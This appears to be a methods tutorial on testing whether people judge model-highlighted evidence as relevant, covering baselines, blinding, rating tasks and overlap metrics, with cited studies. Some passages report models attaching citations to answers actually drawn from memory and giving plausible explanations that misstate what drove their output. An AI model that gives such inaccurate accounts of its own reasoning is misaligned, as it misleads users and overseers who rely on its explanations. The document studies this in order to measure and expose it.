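# Testing Whether People Judge Model-Highlighted Evidence as Relevant

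## What a relevance judgement measures

Machine-learning models mostly don't leave a readable record of how they reach a result, and the field of explainable AI tries to supply one. Its simplest product is highlighted evidence, the parts of an input or of a model's written reasoning that an explanation marks as important to the model's output. To evaluate these highlights, researchers often ask people, called raters, whether the marked parts are relevant. Sometimes a language model does the rating instead. The rater's answer is a relevance judgement, a verdict on whether a piece of evidence bears on a stated label or answer.

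Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns texts to categories, labels hotel reviews as positive or negative. Given the review "spotless rooms, but the staff were rude when we arrived on Tuesday", it outputs "negative". An attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its importance to the output, then ranks "rude" highest among the words. Nearly any rater who sees the review, the label and the highlighted word will call "rude" relevant, but what the experimenter has learned from that is less obvious.

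### Where highlighted evidence comes from

The most common highlights are single words with scores. The simplest way to score a word is to delete it, run the model again and record how far its confidence falls. Suppose the classifier gives the full review a 0.90 probability of being negative. If deleting "rude" lowers that probability to 0.40, "rude" scores 0.50. If deleting "Tuesday" instead lowers it to 0.88, "Tuesday" scores 0.02.

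*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families of other scoring methods. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word. Local surrogates such as LIME fit a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Some researchers use attention weights, which a model computes as it passes information between words, as importance scores. "Rude" matters in the review because it describes the staff, a relationship that single-word scores miss, so some methods score pairs of words or pairs of phrases. One can also ask a language model which words mattered. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that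 labels "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and picks out "boring".

Citations are also a form of highlighted evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them, usually with a marker on each sentence that points to a passage. Like the coloured word, the marker presents that passage as the sentence's source. Some models write the markers along with the answer, while other systems search for supporting documents after the answer is written. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, however well the document fits.

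When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evidence may be a step in that reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored each sentence by resampling. They had the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second batch, they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, then measured how far the distribution of final answers shifted. They also measured how much the model attends to a sentence while writing later ones, and how the later text changes when that attention is blocked. By the resampling measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt mattered more than sentences that carry out a calculation, which most readers would not guess.

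People also produce highlights. A human rationale is the set of parts that a person marks as the reason for a label, with no model involved. In the hotel review, most people would underline "rude" or "the staff were rude". However, people don't reliably mark the same words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of about 20,000 social-media posts, each with three annotators. Their agreement on the marked words is only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

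### Four questions behind "is it relevant?"

A rater can hear the question in at least four ways:

1. Is the evidence relevant to the topic?
2. Does it support the label?
3. Is it enough to establish the label?
4. Did the model use it?

The words of the review differ in whether they are on topic, whether they support the label "negative", and whether they are enough to justify it. "Rooms" is on the topic of hotel quality but favours neither label. "Spotless" is on topic and counts against "negative". "Rude" supports the label but may not be enough, because "the staff were never rude" contains the same word. "The staff were rude" is stronger evidence, though a strict rater might also want evidence about the rooms before calling the whole review negative. "Tuesday" gives little information beyond the day the guest arrived.

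Much of the evidence that people judge relevant to a claim can fail to support it. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs of a factual claim and a piece of evidence, most of it found by web search. They told annotators to mark evidence as relevant if it dealt with the subject of the claim or the same people and places, even if it was not enough to decide whether the claim was true. The annotators marked 5,399 pieces, or 98 percent, as relevant. Of these, they judged that 909 supported the claim, 1,760 refuted it and 2,730 were insufficient to decide. A low rate of support is to be expected, since the claims came from fact-checking sites and many were false. But the relevance judgements alone would not have shown that about five in six of the relevant pieces failed to support the claim.

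*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a context contains enough information to answer a question. It notes that retrieval research uses "relevant" for anything from text that contains the answer to text that merely shares its topic. It instead calls a context sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. The definition also does not start from a given answer, so a rater who is shown the answer "negative" and must say whether the highlight establishes it has a slightly different task.

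(There is a trap in the vocabulary. Explanation research also uses "sufficiency" for a measurement on the model, namely how well the model's confidence holds up when it sees only the highlighted evidence. Muscato and colleagues use it that way. A rater's sense that the evidence is enough is something else.)

The wording of the evidence can't show whether the model used it, because that depends on what caused the model's answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes this distinction for citations, where a source can support a claim without the model having used it to generate the claim. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from what it learned in training and then attached a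 document that agreed.

Models sometimes cite a passage for a claim that came from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original date, it had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory, and the share varied with how far the false date was from the true one. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation.

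*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even starker example, from a model's reasoning steps. While solving a competition geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Both remarks read like routine self-checking. Resampling the solution from each remark showed that one did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a single point, raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent. A rater who saw only the text would have little reason to rate one remark above the other.

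### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating the two after finding that many authors conflated them or never stated which one they were testing. Of the four questions above, only the one about whether the model used the evidence concerns faithfulness. Answers about topic, support and whether the evidence is enough all contribute to plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people's judgements of an explanation can measure only plausibility.

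Two classifiers make the difference concrete. Both label the hotel review "negative". One relies on "rude". The other relies on "Tuesday", say because its training reviews happened to include a run of complaints from guests who arrived on Tuesdays. An explanation may mark either word for either classifier, which gives four combinations:

| The classifier relied on | The explanation marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
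|---|---|---|---|
| "rude" | "rude" | yes | yes |
| "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" | no | yes |
| "Tuesday" | "rude" | yes | no |
| "rude" | "Tuesday" | no | no |

Raters who see "rude" marked will approve of it whichever classifier produced the label, because nothing on the page differs. When the classifier relied on "Tuesday" and the explanation marks "Tuesday", raters object, even though the explanation accurately describes a bad classifier. When the explanation marks "rude" for that same classifier, raters approve and the fault stays hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case in a setting such as a court, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible-looking explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. When the explanation marks "Tuesday" for a classifier that relied on "rude", the explanation is inaccurate, but raters would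 at least notice that something was wrong.

The yes and no entries are a simplification. A real classifier would probably draw on both words to some extent, and Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degrees. The citation literature also uses "faithful" more narrowly. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the model relied on the document and the document supports the statement. An accurate "Tuesday" highlight would not meet that standard, since "Tuesday" does not support "negative". Requiring support is a bad idea for explanations in general, because it excludes the highlights that expose a model's poor reasons.

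The same combinations occur in reasoning texts. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that a written derivation can be a valid path to the solution and convince readers without being the computation the model performed.

The "Tuesday" classifier is hypothetical, but some real classifiers do rely on irrelevant words. In 2021, *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* looked for such words by comparing which words mattered to classifiers across datasets. Words like "good" and "terrible" should matter in every dataset, while accidental cues should not. One such cue was "bread". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a stricter test because a word can correlate with a label in the training data without the model using it. They edited suspected cues out of the text while preserving its meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. For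 a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, 9 of 10 suspected cues passed this test. None passed for sentiment classifiers, which are the most similar to the hotel example. A "Tuesday" classifier is therefore possible, but these results don't justify assuming that the typical sentiment model is one.

### Why people run these tests

Experimenters often use relevance judgements to compare explanation methods. For example, they might run two attribution methods on the same classifier and reviews, then ask raters which highlights are more relevant. They can also skip the raters and count how much the highlights overlap with stored human rationales, which Sun describes as a common proxy for plausibility. Which method does best depends on the property measured. When Sun compared scored words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, the pairs of phrases did best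 on most properties, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human highlights and comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted evidence is removed.

Another aim is to check evidence that users will read. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call citations the part of an answer that a careful reader checks. Someone who wants to verify that Heath Ledger played the Joker needs a passage that supports the claim, whether or not the model drew on that passage. In one of their cases, the model gave the right answer and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. A rater who checks only for topic would accept that summary, which is on roughly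 the right topic but did not originally contain the answer. With their baseline model, citations followed the planted words for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for about 3 percent on a set drawn from the wider web.

The remaining aim is to find models that rely on bad reasons, which changes what a rater's "no" means. In a comparison of methods, a "no" to "Tuesday" counts against the method that marked it. In a search for bad reasons, the same "no" identifies one, but only if the classifier relied on "Tuesday". If it relied on "rude", the raters have found a fault in the explanation rather than the classifier.

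## Choosing the cases and the comparison highlights

Suppose raters see 100 hotel reviews that a classifier has labelled, each with one highlighted sentence, and they judge that sentence relevant to the label in 72 of them. That result alone doesn't show that the attribution method works, because some reviews may contain only relevant sentences. One might read, in full: "The staff were rude. Our room smelled of smoke. Breakfast was cold. We left a day early." Every sentence there supports "negative", so a method that picked one at random would do just as well.

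To find out how much of the 72 is due to the reviews themselves, the experimenter also highlights a random sentence in each review and asks raters the same question about it. Say they judge 51 of those 100 relevant. The method's advantage is then 21 points, with a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 21 gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 34 points. The method very probably beats chance, but its advantage could be slight or large.

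This formula treats the two sets of sentences as unrelated, although they come from the same reviews. A paired calculation uses the reviews where the two verdicts differ. If raters approved only the method's sentence in 30 reviews and only the random one in 9, the difference is still 21 points, but the standard error is √(30 + 9 − 21²/100) / 100, or 5.9 points. The interval then narrows to about 9 to 33. Narrowing it much further would require a larger sample.

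Random highlights can score well. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed crowd workers only the top-scoring words of a text and asked them to guess its category. With 30 words from each news item, workers identified the category of 82 out of 100 items when LIME chose the words and 77 when the words were random. With five words, they identified 33 using LIME's words and 46 using random ones.

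The random score also helps in choosing cases. If raters approve 95 percent of random sentences, no method can show much advantage, and the sample needs more texts with evidence on both sides, like the review with spotless rooms and rude staff. But because testing only mixed reviews would show only how the methods perform on mixed reviews, it's safer to draw from the inputs the classifier normally receives, add extra mixed ones if they are rare, and report the two groups separately.

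### Matching the random highlights

A random highlight should be as long as the method's. People guess a label more easily when they see more of the text, so *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) used random spans with the same total number of words as the model's highlights. Sun matched token counts in the same way for tests on the model. The random highlight should also match the method's in form. Attribution methods that score phrases should be compared with random phrases, and a method that marks mostly nouns and adjectives easily beats a baseline that often marks "the".

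The random draw should also leave out whatever the method highlighted. *XU-RS* (2026) did this when it measured how much attribution fell on an eight-token clue in a medical question. Its control windows were unbroken eight-token stretches that contained no part of the clue. In a four-sentence review, an unrestricted draw would pick the highlighted sentence a quarter of the time and shrink the expected difference by a quarter. The experimenter should not exclude other sentences because they look relevant, since the baseline measures how often a random draw picks such sentences.

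Position is harder to deal with, because some attribution methods favour certain places in a text regardless of content. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. All six attribution methods they tried still produced non-random patterns. On strings of full stops and commas, for example, a plain gradient method strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate variant, spread its choices more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. If reviewers tend to open with their verdict, a method biased toward the start will pick relevant sentences without detecting anything about the classifier.

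Correcting for position alone may not be enough, as Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) found in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, a study of ordinary readers' highlights on web pages. Using 120 documents, each marked by at least 12 readers, they tested whether a language model told to rank sentences by importance would keep the ones readers had marked most. This isn't a test of explanations, but it has the same statistical problem. Readers mark early sentences and long sentences more often, so any selector that tends to pick either will seem to agree with them.

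To check their corrections, they simulated null cases, in which a selector chose sentences using only position and length, not readers' marks. Any effect reported in these cases is a false positive, and the nominal rate was 2.5 percent. Comparing sentences only with others at a similar depth in the document gave false positives in 20 to 36 percent of null cases, depending on how strongly the simulated selector relied on position and length. Matching on both position and length lowered the rate to between 4.5 and 7 percent, still above nominal.

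They compared a marked sentence only with unmarked sentences from the same document that were within 5 percent of it in both relative position and length rank. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 percent of the marked sentences and 19.9 percent of their matched neighbours. The rule excluded the 37.9 percent of marked sentences that had no acceptable match, and the typical remaining sentence had only about two matches.

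A four-sentence hotel review will almost never contain such a partner. The experimenter can instead borrow positions across reviews. If the method marked the first sentence of one review, the experimenter marks the first sentence of another review of similar length, and continues until the random highlights have the same spread of positions as the method's. The experimenter can then check that the two sets of highlights have similar average lengths. The unmatched comparison is also worth reporting, because a classifier may really rely on opening sentences, and under matching a method that accurately marks them will lose credit for doing so.

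### Rules, people and rival methods

A simple rule, such as "mark the first sentence" or "mark the sentence with the most words from a list of complaints", is often harder to beat than random highlights. In *The Long Tail, Not the Front Page* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), two standard methods that pick the sentences most similar to the rest of a document predicted readers' highlights less well than ranking sentences from first to last. A model trained on readers' marks beat this position rule by 0.044 in average precision, a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. Matching for position removes a position rule's advantage by design, so the comparison between the method and the rule has to be unmatched.

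Keyword rules can still show an advantage after matching. In the 120-document study, the advantage for marked sentences over their neighbours averaged 0.196 across documents for GPT-5.4 and 0.088, nearly half as much, for a word-counting heuristic from 1958. Comparing the model only with random selection would not have revealed this.

Human-made highlights provide a reference point for the method's score. Someone who hasn't seen the method's choices marks one sentence per review, and raters judge those sentences too. If they approve 75 percent of them, the method's 72 percent is about as good as a person's score, but if they approve 98 percent, it isn't. Nakayashiki and Watanabe scored a single reader against the rest of the crowd and got 0.182. Without that score, it would be hard to tell whether GPT-5.4's 0.184 on the same documents was good. The reader's score isn't an upper limit, since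 Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230.

The last comparison is with another attribution method, run on the same classifier and texts with the same amount of highlighting. Results from other studies are a poor substitute because a method's ranking can differ between setups. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) asked people to guess a classifier's output from three highlighted fragments, and LIME did best overall. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test five years later with a different kind of classifier and showed people more words. LIME came last on both datasets, slightly below random.

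### Correct and wrong predictions

Many experimenters test explanations only on inputs that the model classified correctly. Lu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice, and *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) did the same with movie reviews, keeping the 166 out of 200 that both of its models classified correctly. This makes the questions straightforward, because raters agree with the label they see, but it also removes many of the cases in which the model relied on poor evidence.

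The hypothetical classifier that relies on "Tuesday" shows why. It correctly labels a complaint from a guest who arrived on a Tuesday as "negative", and the review probably contains real grounds for complaint that an explanation could highlight instead of "Tuesday". But it also predicts "negative" for "We arrived on Tuesday to a warm welcome", which is wrong. Nothing in that sentence supports the label, so raters will object to almost any highlight, which gives the experimenter a reason to look closer. A sample of correct predictions never includes this second review. Filtering by predicted probability also loses cases, because it discards the inputs on which the model was uncertain.

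Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 50 correctly classified and 50 misclassified product reviews and reported the two groups separately. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a method gained points when people guessed the label the classifier had actually given, right or wrong:

| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 |

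DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, scores fairly well on correct predictions but no better than random phrases on wrong ones, so its combined score of 0.23 doesn't represent either group. The table doesn't show whether DeepLIFT failed on the wrong predictions or accurately showed reasons that made no sense to people. Finding out would require a test on the model.

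The result depends heavily on which label raters judge against. When Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment on misclassified movie reviews, the score of integrated gradients with five words fell from 74 to 21, close to the 19 for random words. However, they counted a worker's guess as right only if it matched the review's true label. A highlight that showed which words had misled the classifier would therefore lead workers to the wrong label and count as a failure. Raters in a relevance test should instead judge against the label the model gave, and the test should have a separate random baseline for wrong predictions.

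Wrong predictions are usually rare, so the experimenter has to oversample them, which makes the pooled approval rate misleading. For example, a classifier might be right 90 percent of the time, with raters approving 80 percent of highlights on correct predictions and 30 percent on wrong ones. A sample split evenly between correct and wrong predictions gives an overall approval rate of 55 percent. Weighting the groups by how often they occur gives 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30, or 75 percent. Anyone who wants a single number should use the weighted rate and report the rates for both groups beside it.

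### Blinding and order

Raters should not know which method, if any, made the highlight they are judging. This means using the same colour and layout for every condition, mixing the conditions in random order, and removing accidental clues. Participants told Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni that they sometimes marked down a phrase because it straddled two sentences, so a random baseline will lose points for that alone if its highlights cross sentence boundaries and the method's don't.

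Each rater should also see each text only once. Lu and colleagues enforced this rule so that workers could not answer from memory. One rater can judge the method's sentence in the first review and the random sentence in the second, while another rater does the reverse, so the comparison is still paired by review.

One reason not to mention AI to raters is that their attitudes to it can affect their judgements. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures described as correct "according to the AI". Among participants whose attitudes to AI had been surveyed beforehand, those more favourable to it accepted more wrong figures. Answering "no" should also be as easy as answering "yes", because participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer of them. A box asking for a reason only after a "no"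 may have the same effect, so it should follow both answers or neither. An early run of wrong figures had no clear effect on later judgements.

A highlight can influence raters even when they don't know where it came from. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), groups of five people labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. Without help, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap was 81 to 87 percent, including in a version that didn't say where the suggestions came from. In an evaluation of GPT-4, the higher overlap would have looked like strong independent support for its labels.

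Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far arguments can move people even on everyday common sense. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and used the right answer and one wrong answer to each. People rated how plausible an answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) under four conditions: with no argument, with an argument for the answer, with an argument against it, or with both. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, and five people rated each answer in each condition. The mean ratings moved as follows, compared with no argument:

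| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, social | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Right, general | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, general | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

An argument in favour of a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but surprisingly, an argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of each change could reflect a different set of raters. Comparing ratings given with arguments for and against an answer avoids this problem, and these differ by between 0.63 and 1.12 points.

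A highlight is weaker than a written argument, but it points to one side's evidence, so it probably sways raters at least a little. Model raters can be swayed too. In one comparison in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models that judged answers about images rejected 73.0 percent of wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation and 57.5 percent when they came with one.

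The remedy is to collect the rater's own view first. The rater reads the plain review, labels it and marks the sentence that decided the label. Once those answers are locked, the page shows the model's label and highlighted sentence, with the relevance question. The first step also supplies the human-made highlights for the comparison. However, a rater who has just marked "the staff were rude" may judge a highlight on a different sentence more harshly. Letting a random half of the raters skip the first step would show how large that effect is.

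## Asking raters about the evidence

Experimenters use four main tasks to test whether raters find highlights relevant. Raters can judge a highlight, choose between two highlighted copies of a text, mark the text themselves, or guess the label from the highlight alone. The same highlights can do very well on one task and badly on another.

### Rating a highlighted part

The simplest task shows the whole hotel review with one part highlighted:

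> The label for this review is "negative". Does the highlighted part support that label? Yes / Partly / No

This wording asks only about support for the label, not about the topic or what the classifier used.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked raters for yes-or-no judgments of the evidence. They trained a language model to write a label and then an explanation, which in two of their datasets consisted of passages copied from the input. Raters saw the text, the predicted label and one passage at a time. Five people judged each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation passed if most of them accepted it. Each batch of ten examples also contained a question with a known answer, and the researchers discarded and repeated any batch in which a rater got it wrong.

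On movie reviews, 94 percent of the model's explanations passed, as did 99 percent of the human rationales included in the dataset. The other dataset, MultiRC, is a reading test in which the model decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. On MultiRC, only 50 percent of the model's explanations and 51 percent of the human ones passed.

If raters reject half of the human evidence, the problem is probably the task. MultiRC's questions are designed to need several sentences, but raters judged one sentence at a time. One question was what the operators' uniforms at a chip factory look like, and the human-marked sentence on the form was "They look more like workers in a bakery." That is poor evidence without the earlier sentence about nylon uniforms and hair nets. The form also told raters not to read the whole passage, and asked whether the explanation made sense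 rather than whether it supported the label. When the evidence is spread over several sentences, raters should see all of it at once.

The movie-review form may have been too lenient. One awkwardly worded instruction seems to mean that raters should accept a phrase that fits the label even if the review as a whole supports the opposite label. Under that rule, "spotless" is good evidence for "positive" even in a review full of complaints.

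Narang and colleagues note a more basic limitation, which is that raters who see only the selected passages can tell when a passage doesn't belong, but not when the model left something out. Suppose a guest complains about smoke, noise, a cold breakfast and rude staff, and the explanation marks only the breakfast. Raters approve that one highlight, so the explanation scores 100 percent despite missing three of the four complaints. A method can even improve its score by marking fewer passages, as long as it keeps the ones raters are most likely to approve.

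It also helps to ask raters, "Does any part that is not highlighted support the label at least as strongly?" A "yes" identifies a review where researchers need to check whether the classifier ignored that part. It doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because the classifier may have done so.

The answer options matter too, as an audit by Byun, Poth and colleagues (2026), in *UNICORN*, shows. They were building a benchmark for systems that shorten retrieved documents, and needed to know which passages supported each answer. For most of their datasets, two language models received the question, the answer and the document, and marked the supporting passages. These marks aren't explanations of a model's own output, but rating them is the same task. Two of the paper's co-authors judged 1,057 marked spans:

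| Verdict | Spans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully relevant | 684 | 64.7% |
| Partly relevant | 260 | 24.6% |
| Not relevant | 113 | 10.7% |

With only "yes" and "no" as options, the approval rate could have been anywhere from 65 to 89 percent, depending on how raters answered for the quarter they considered partly relevant. A middle option counts that quarter separately.

The audit also found that raters judged 3.8 percent of the spans marked by both models irrelevant, compared with 19.9 percent of those marked by only one. An experimenter with little money for raters could therefore check the single-model spans first. The gap may partly reflect the documents, because 109 of the 113 irrelevant spans came from one collection of long, multi-document examples. The raters were also judging their own benchmark, and at first only one of them reviewed each question. When both rated a subset of 822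 spans, they agreed on 81 percent.

Byun and colleagues asked separately whether the marked evidence was enough to answer the question, and found a problem that might not show up in the relevance ratings. In financial tables, the models often marked the right row but left out the column headings. The row is relevant, but without headings a reader can't tell which year or unit a figure refers to. Of the 12 financial questions, 5 had enough evidence. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask for headings, all 8 of the financial questions they rechecked had enough evidence, up from 4.

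*VisExMEM* (2026) makes the same separation for images. Its raters use one five-point scale to score how accurately a highlighted region picks out the evidence relevant to a claim, and another to score whether the region is enough to decide if the image supports the claim. For the hotel review, the second question might be, "If you saw only the highlighted part, could you tell that the review is negative?"

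### Choosing between two versions

When the aim is to compare two attribution methods, raters can look at both results side by side:

> These two copies of a review have different highlights. Which highlights better support the label "negative"? Left / Right / Both equally well / Both equally badly

People often find it easier to choose the better of two things than to rate each on a scale. A strict rater and a lenient one may also make the same choice, even though their approval rates would differ.

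*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* used this task in 2019 with two movie-review classifiers. Both gave each sentence a weight and based their prediction on the weighted sentences, but only one had learned its weights from sentences that people had marked as reasons. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review in random order, each with one classifier's three top-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered "equal". A result needed at least two workers to agree.

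The two classifiers could select very different sentences. For a negative review of a comedy, the top sentence from the classifier trained without human rationales summarized the plot, in which three men sell drugs to raise money. The top sentence from the other classifier said that the jokes fall flat.

A second comparison set the classifier trained without rationales against three random sentences. These are the results over 166 reviews:

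| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with rationales vs trained without | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Trained without rationales vs random | 57% | 16% | 27% |

The first comparison gives a lead of 23 points. The paired calculation used earlier for the hotel reviews puts the 95% interval at about 11 to 35 points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the winning classifier had learned from people which sentences they pick, so it's not very surprising that people preferred its choices.

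The random sentences won or tied 43 percent of the time. That rate is less surprising given that the reviews averaged 32 sentences, about 8 of which people had marked as reasons. Three random sentences from such a review include at least one marked sentence about 59 percent of the time.

The "equal" answers are hard to interpret because workers were told to choose that option both when the two sets of highlights were equally good and when neither was any good. The sample wording above separates these cases. Some ties probably also arose because the highlights overlapped. The two classifiers shared at least one of their three sentences in about two thirds of the reviews. Separate results for the reviews with no shared sentences would give a sharper comparison.

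A method can also win the comparison without highlighting good evidence. If one method marks "Tuesday" and the other marks "on", raters may well prefer "Tuesday" even if neither word is relevant. The comparison with random sentences was therefore worth adding, and it would have been useful to run it for the winning classifier as well. With more than two methods, the experimenter has to compare them in pairs or ask raters to rank the evidence.

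Raters can also be swayed by the amount of highlighting. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a related task in 2019. People saw one text with highlights from two classifiers and said which classifier was more reasonable. The researchers had deliberately made one classifier worse. For product reviews, they did this by stopping its training after a single pass through the data. A score of 1 meant people confidently picked the better classifier, and −1 meant they confidently picked the worse one.

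On the product reviews, all nine explanation methods scored between −0.07 and 0.07, and random highlights scored 0.02. The three workers who judged each pair hardly agreed beyond chance. When two explanations were about equally good in content, people preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. This may be why a method that usually marked only a few fragments for the better classifier did poorly. Both versions should therefore match as closely as possible in the number of separate fragments, as well as in the number of highlighted words.

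### Marking the text unaided

In the tasks so far, raters react to highlights that someone else has chosen. They can instead mark the text before seeing any, after which a program measures how far an explanation overlaps with their marks:

> The label for this review is "negative". Mark every part that supports that label.

The explanation can't influence these raters, and their marks show which evidence it missed. The experimenter can also score any number of attribution methods against the same marks without collecting more, which is largely why the approach is popular.

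It is important to ask raters to mark every piece of evidence. If a rater marks "the staff were rude" and stops, an explanation that marks a later complaint about smoke loses points even though the complaint is also evidence. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales and found that the rationales were generally enough to justify the label but often didn't include all the evidence, so they paid for new annotations that did for several of the datasets.

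They scored overlap in two ways. The first, token F1, counts individual words or word pieces. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that the rater also marked, and recall is the share of the rater's words that the explanation also marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second measure, intersection-over-union, compares whole spans. It divides the number of words that both the model and the human marked by the number that either marked. DeYoung and colleagues count a model's span as a match if this ratio is above 0.5 for at least one human span, then compute F1 from the matches.

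Suppose a rater marks "the staff were rude", four words, in the hotel review. Three explanations would score as follows:

| Explanation marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Intersection-over-union | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rude" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | no |
| "the staff were" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | yes |
| "staff were rude when" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | yes |

The explanation "the staff were" gets the best score and "rude" gets the worst, even though "rude" is the only word of complaint. If the rater had marked just "rude", the explanation "rude" would score a perfect 1 on both measures and "the staff were" would score 0. The scores would change only because the rater included less surrounding text.

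*Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) reports cases in which annotators found the same problem in a scientific text but marked spans of different lengths. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), several language models picked out the evidence for scientific claims, and most of their disagreements were also about how much context to include around evidence they agreed on. Asking raters to mark whole sentences removes much of this variation, but the marks then can't show which words within a sentence mattered.

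The two overlap scores can also rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model that selects words from a movie review and predicts the review's label from those words. The version trained without human rationales had a higher token F1 (0.32 vs. 0.29) but a much lower span-match score (0.01 vs. 0.12), probably because it picked scattered words within the human spans, which raises token F1 but rarely covers half a span.

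Overlap can disagree even more with raters' direct judgements, as the results from Narang and colleagues show:

| Dataset | Explanations that raters accepted | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 94% | 0.32 |
| MultiRC | 50% | 0.77 |

Raters judged the model's evidence to be far better on movie reviews than on MultiRC, but its overlap with human rationales was far higher on MultiRC. Both scores are valid. A long movie review contains many phrases that support its label, so a model can mark good ones that the stored rationale lacks. On MultiRC, the model marked mostly the same sentences as people, but raters found single sentences unconvincing whether the model or a person had marked them.

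The researchers also marked examples by hand and scored their own choices against the stored rationales. They got 0.29 on movie reviews and 0.52 on MultiRC, both below the model's scores. They don't conclude that the model explains better than people, because its training included stored rationales and it had probably learned incidental habits of the people who made them. High overlap can therefore come from imitating annotators, and low overlap doesn't mean the evidence is bad.

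The instructions strongly affect how closely annotators agree. When DeYoung and colleagues hired annotators to mark all the evidence in movie reviews, individuals scored an average token F1 of 0.80 against the majority. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average was 0.62. An explanation that scores 0.60 on the Wikipedia questions is therefore about as close to the majority as a single annotator. However, each annotator's own marks counted toward the majority, which raises the human scores somewhat.

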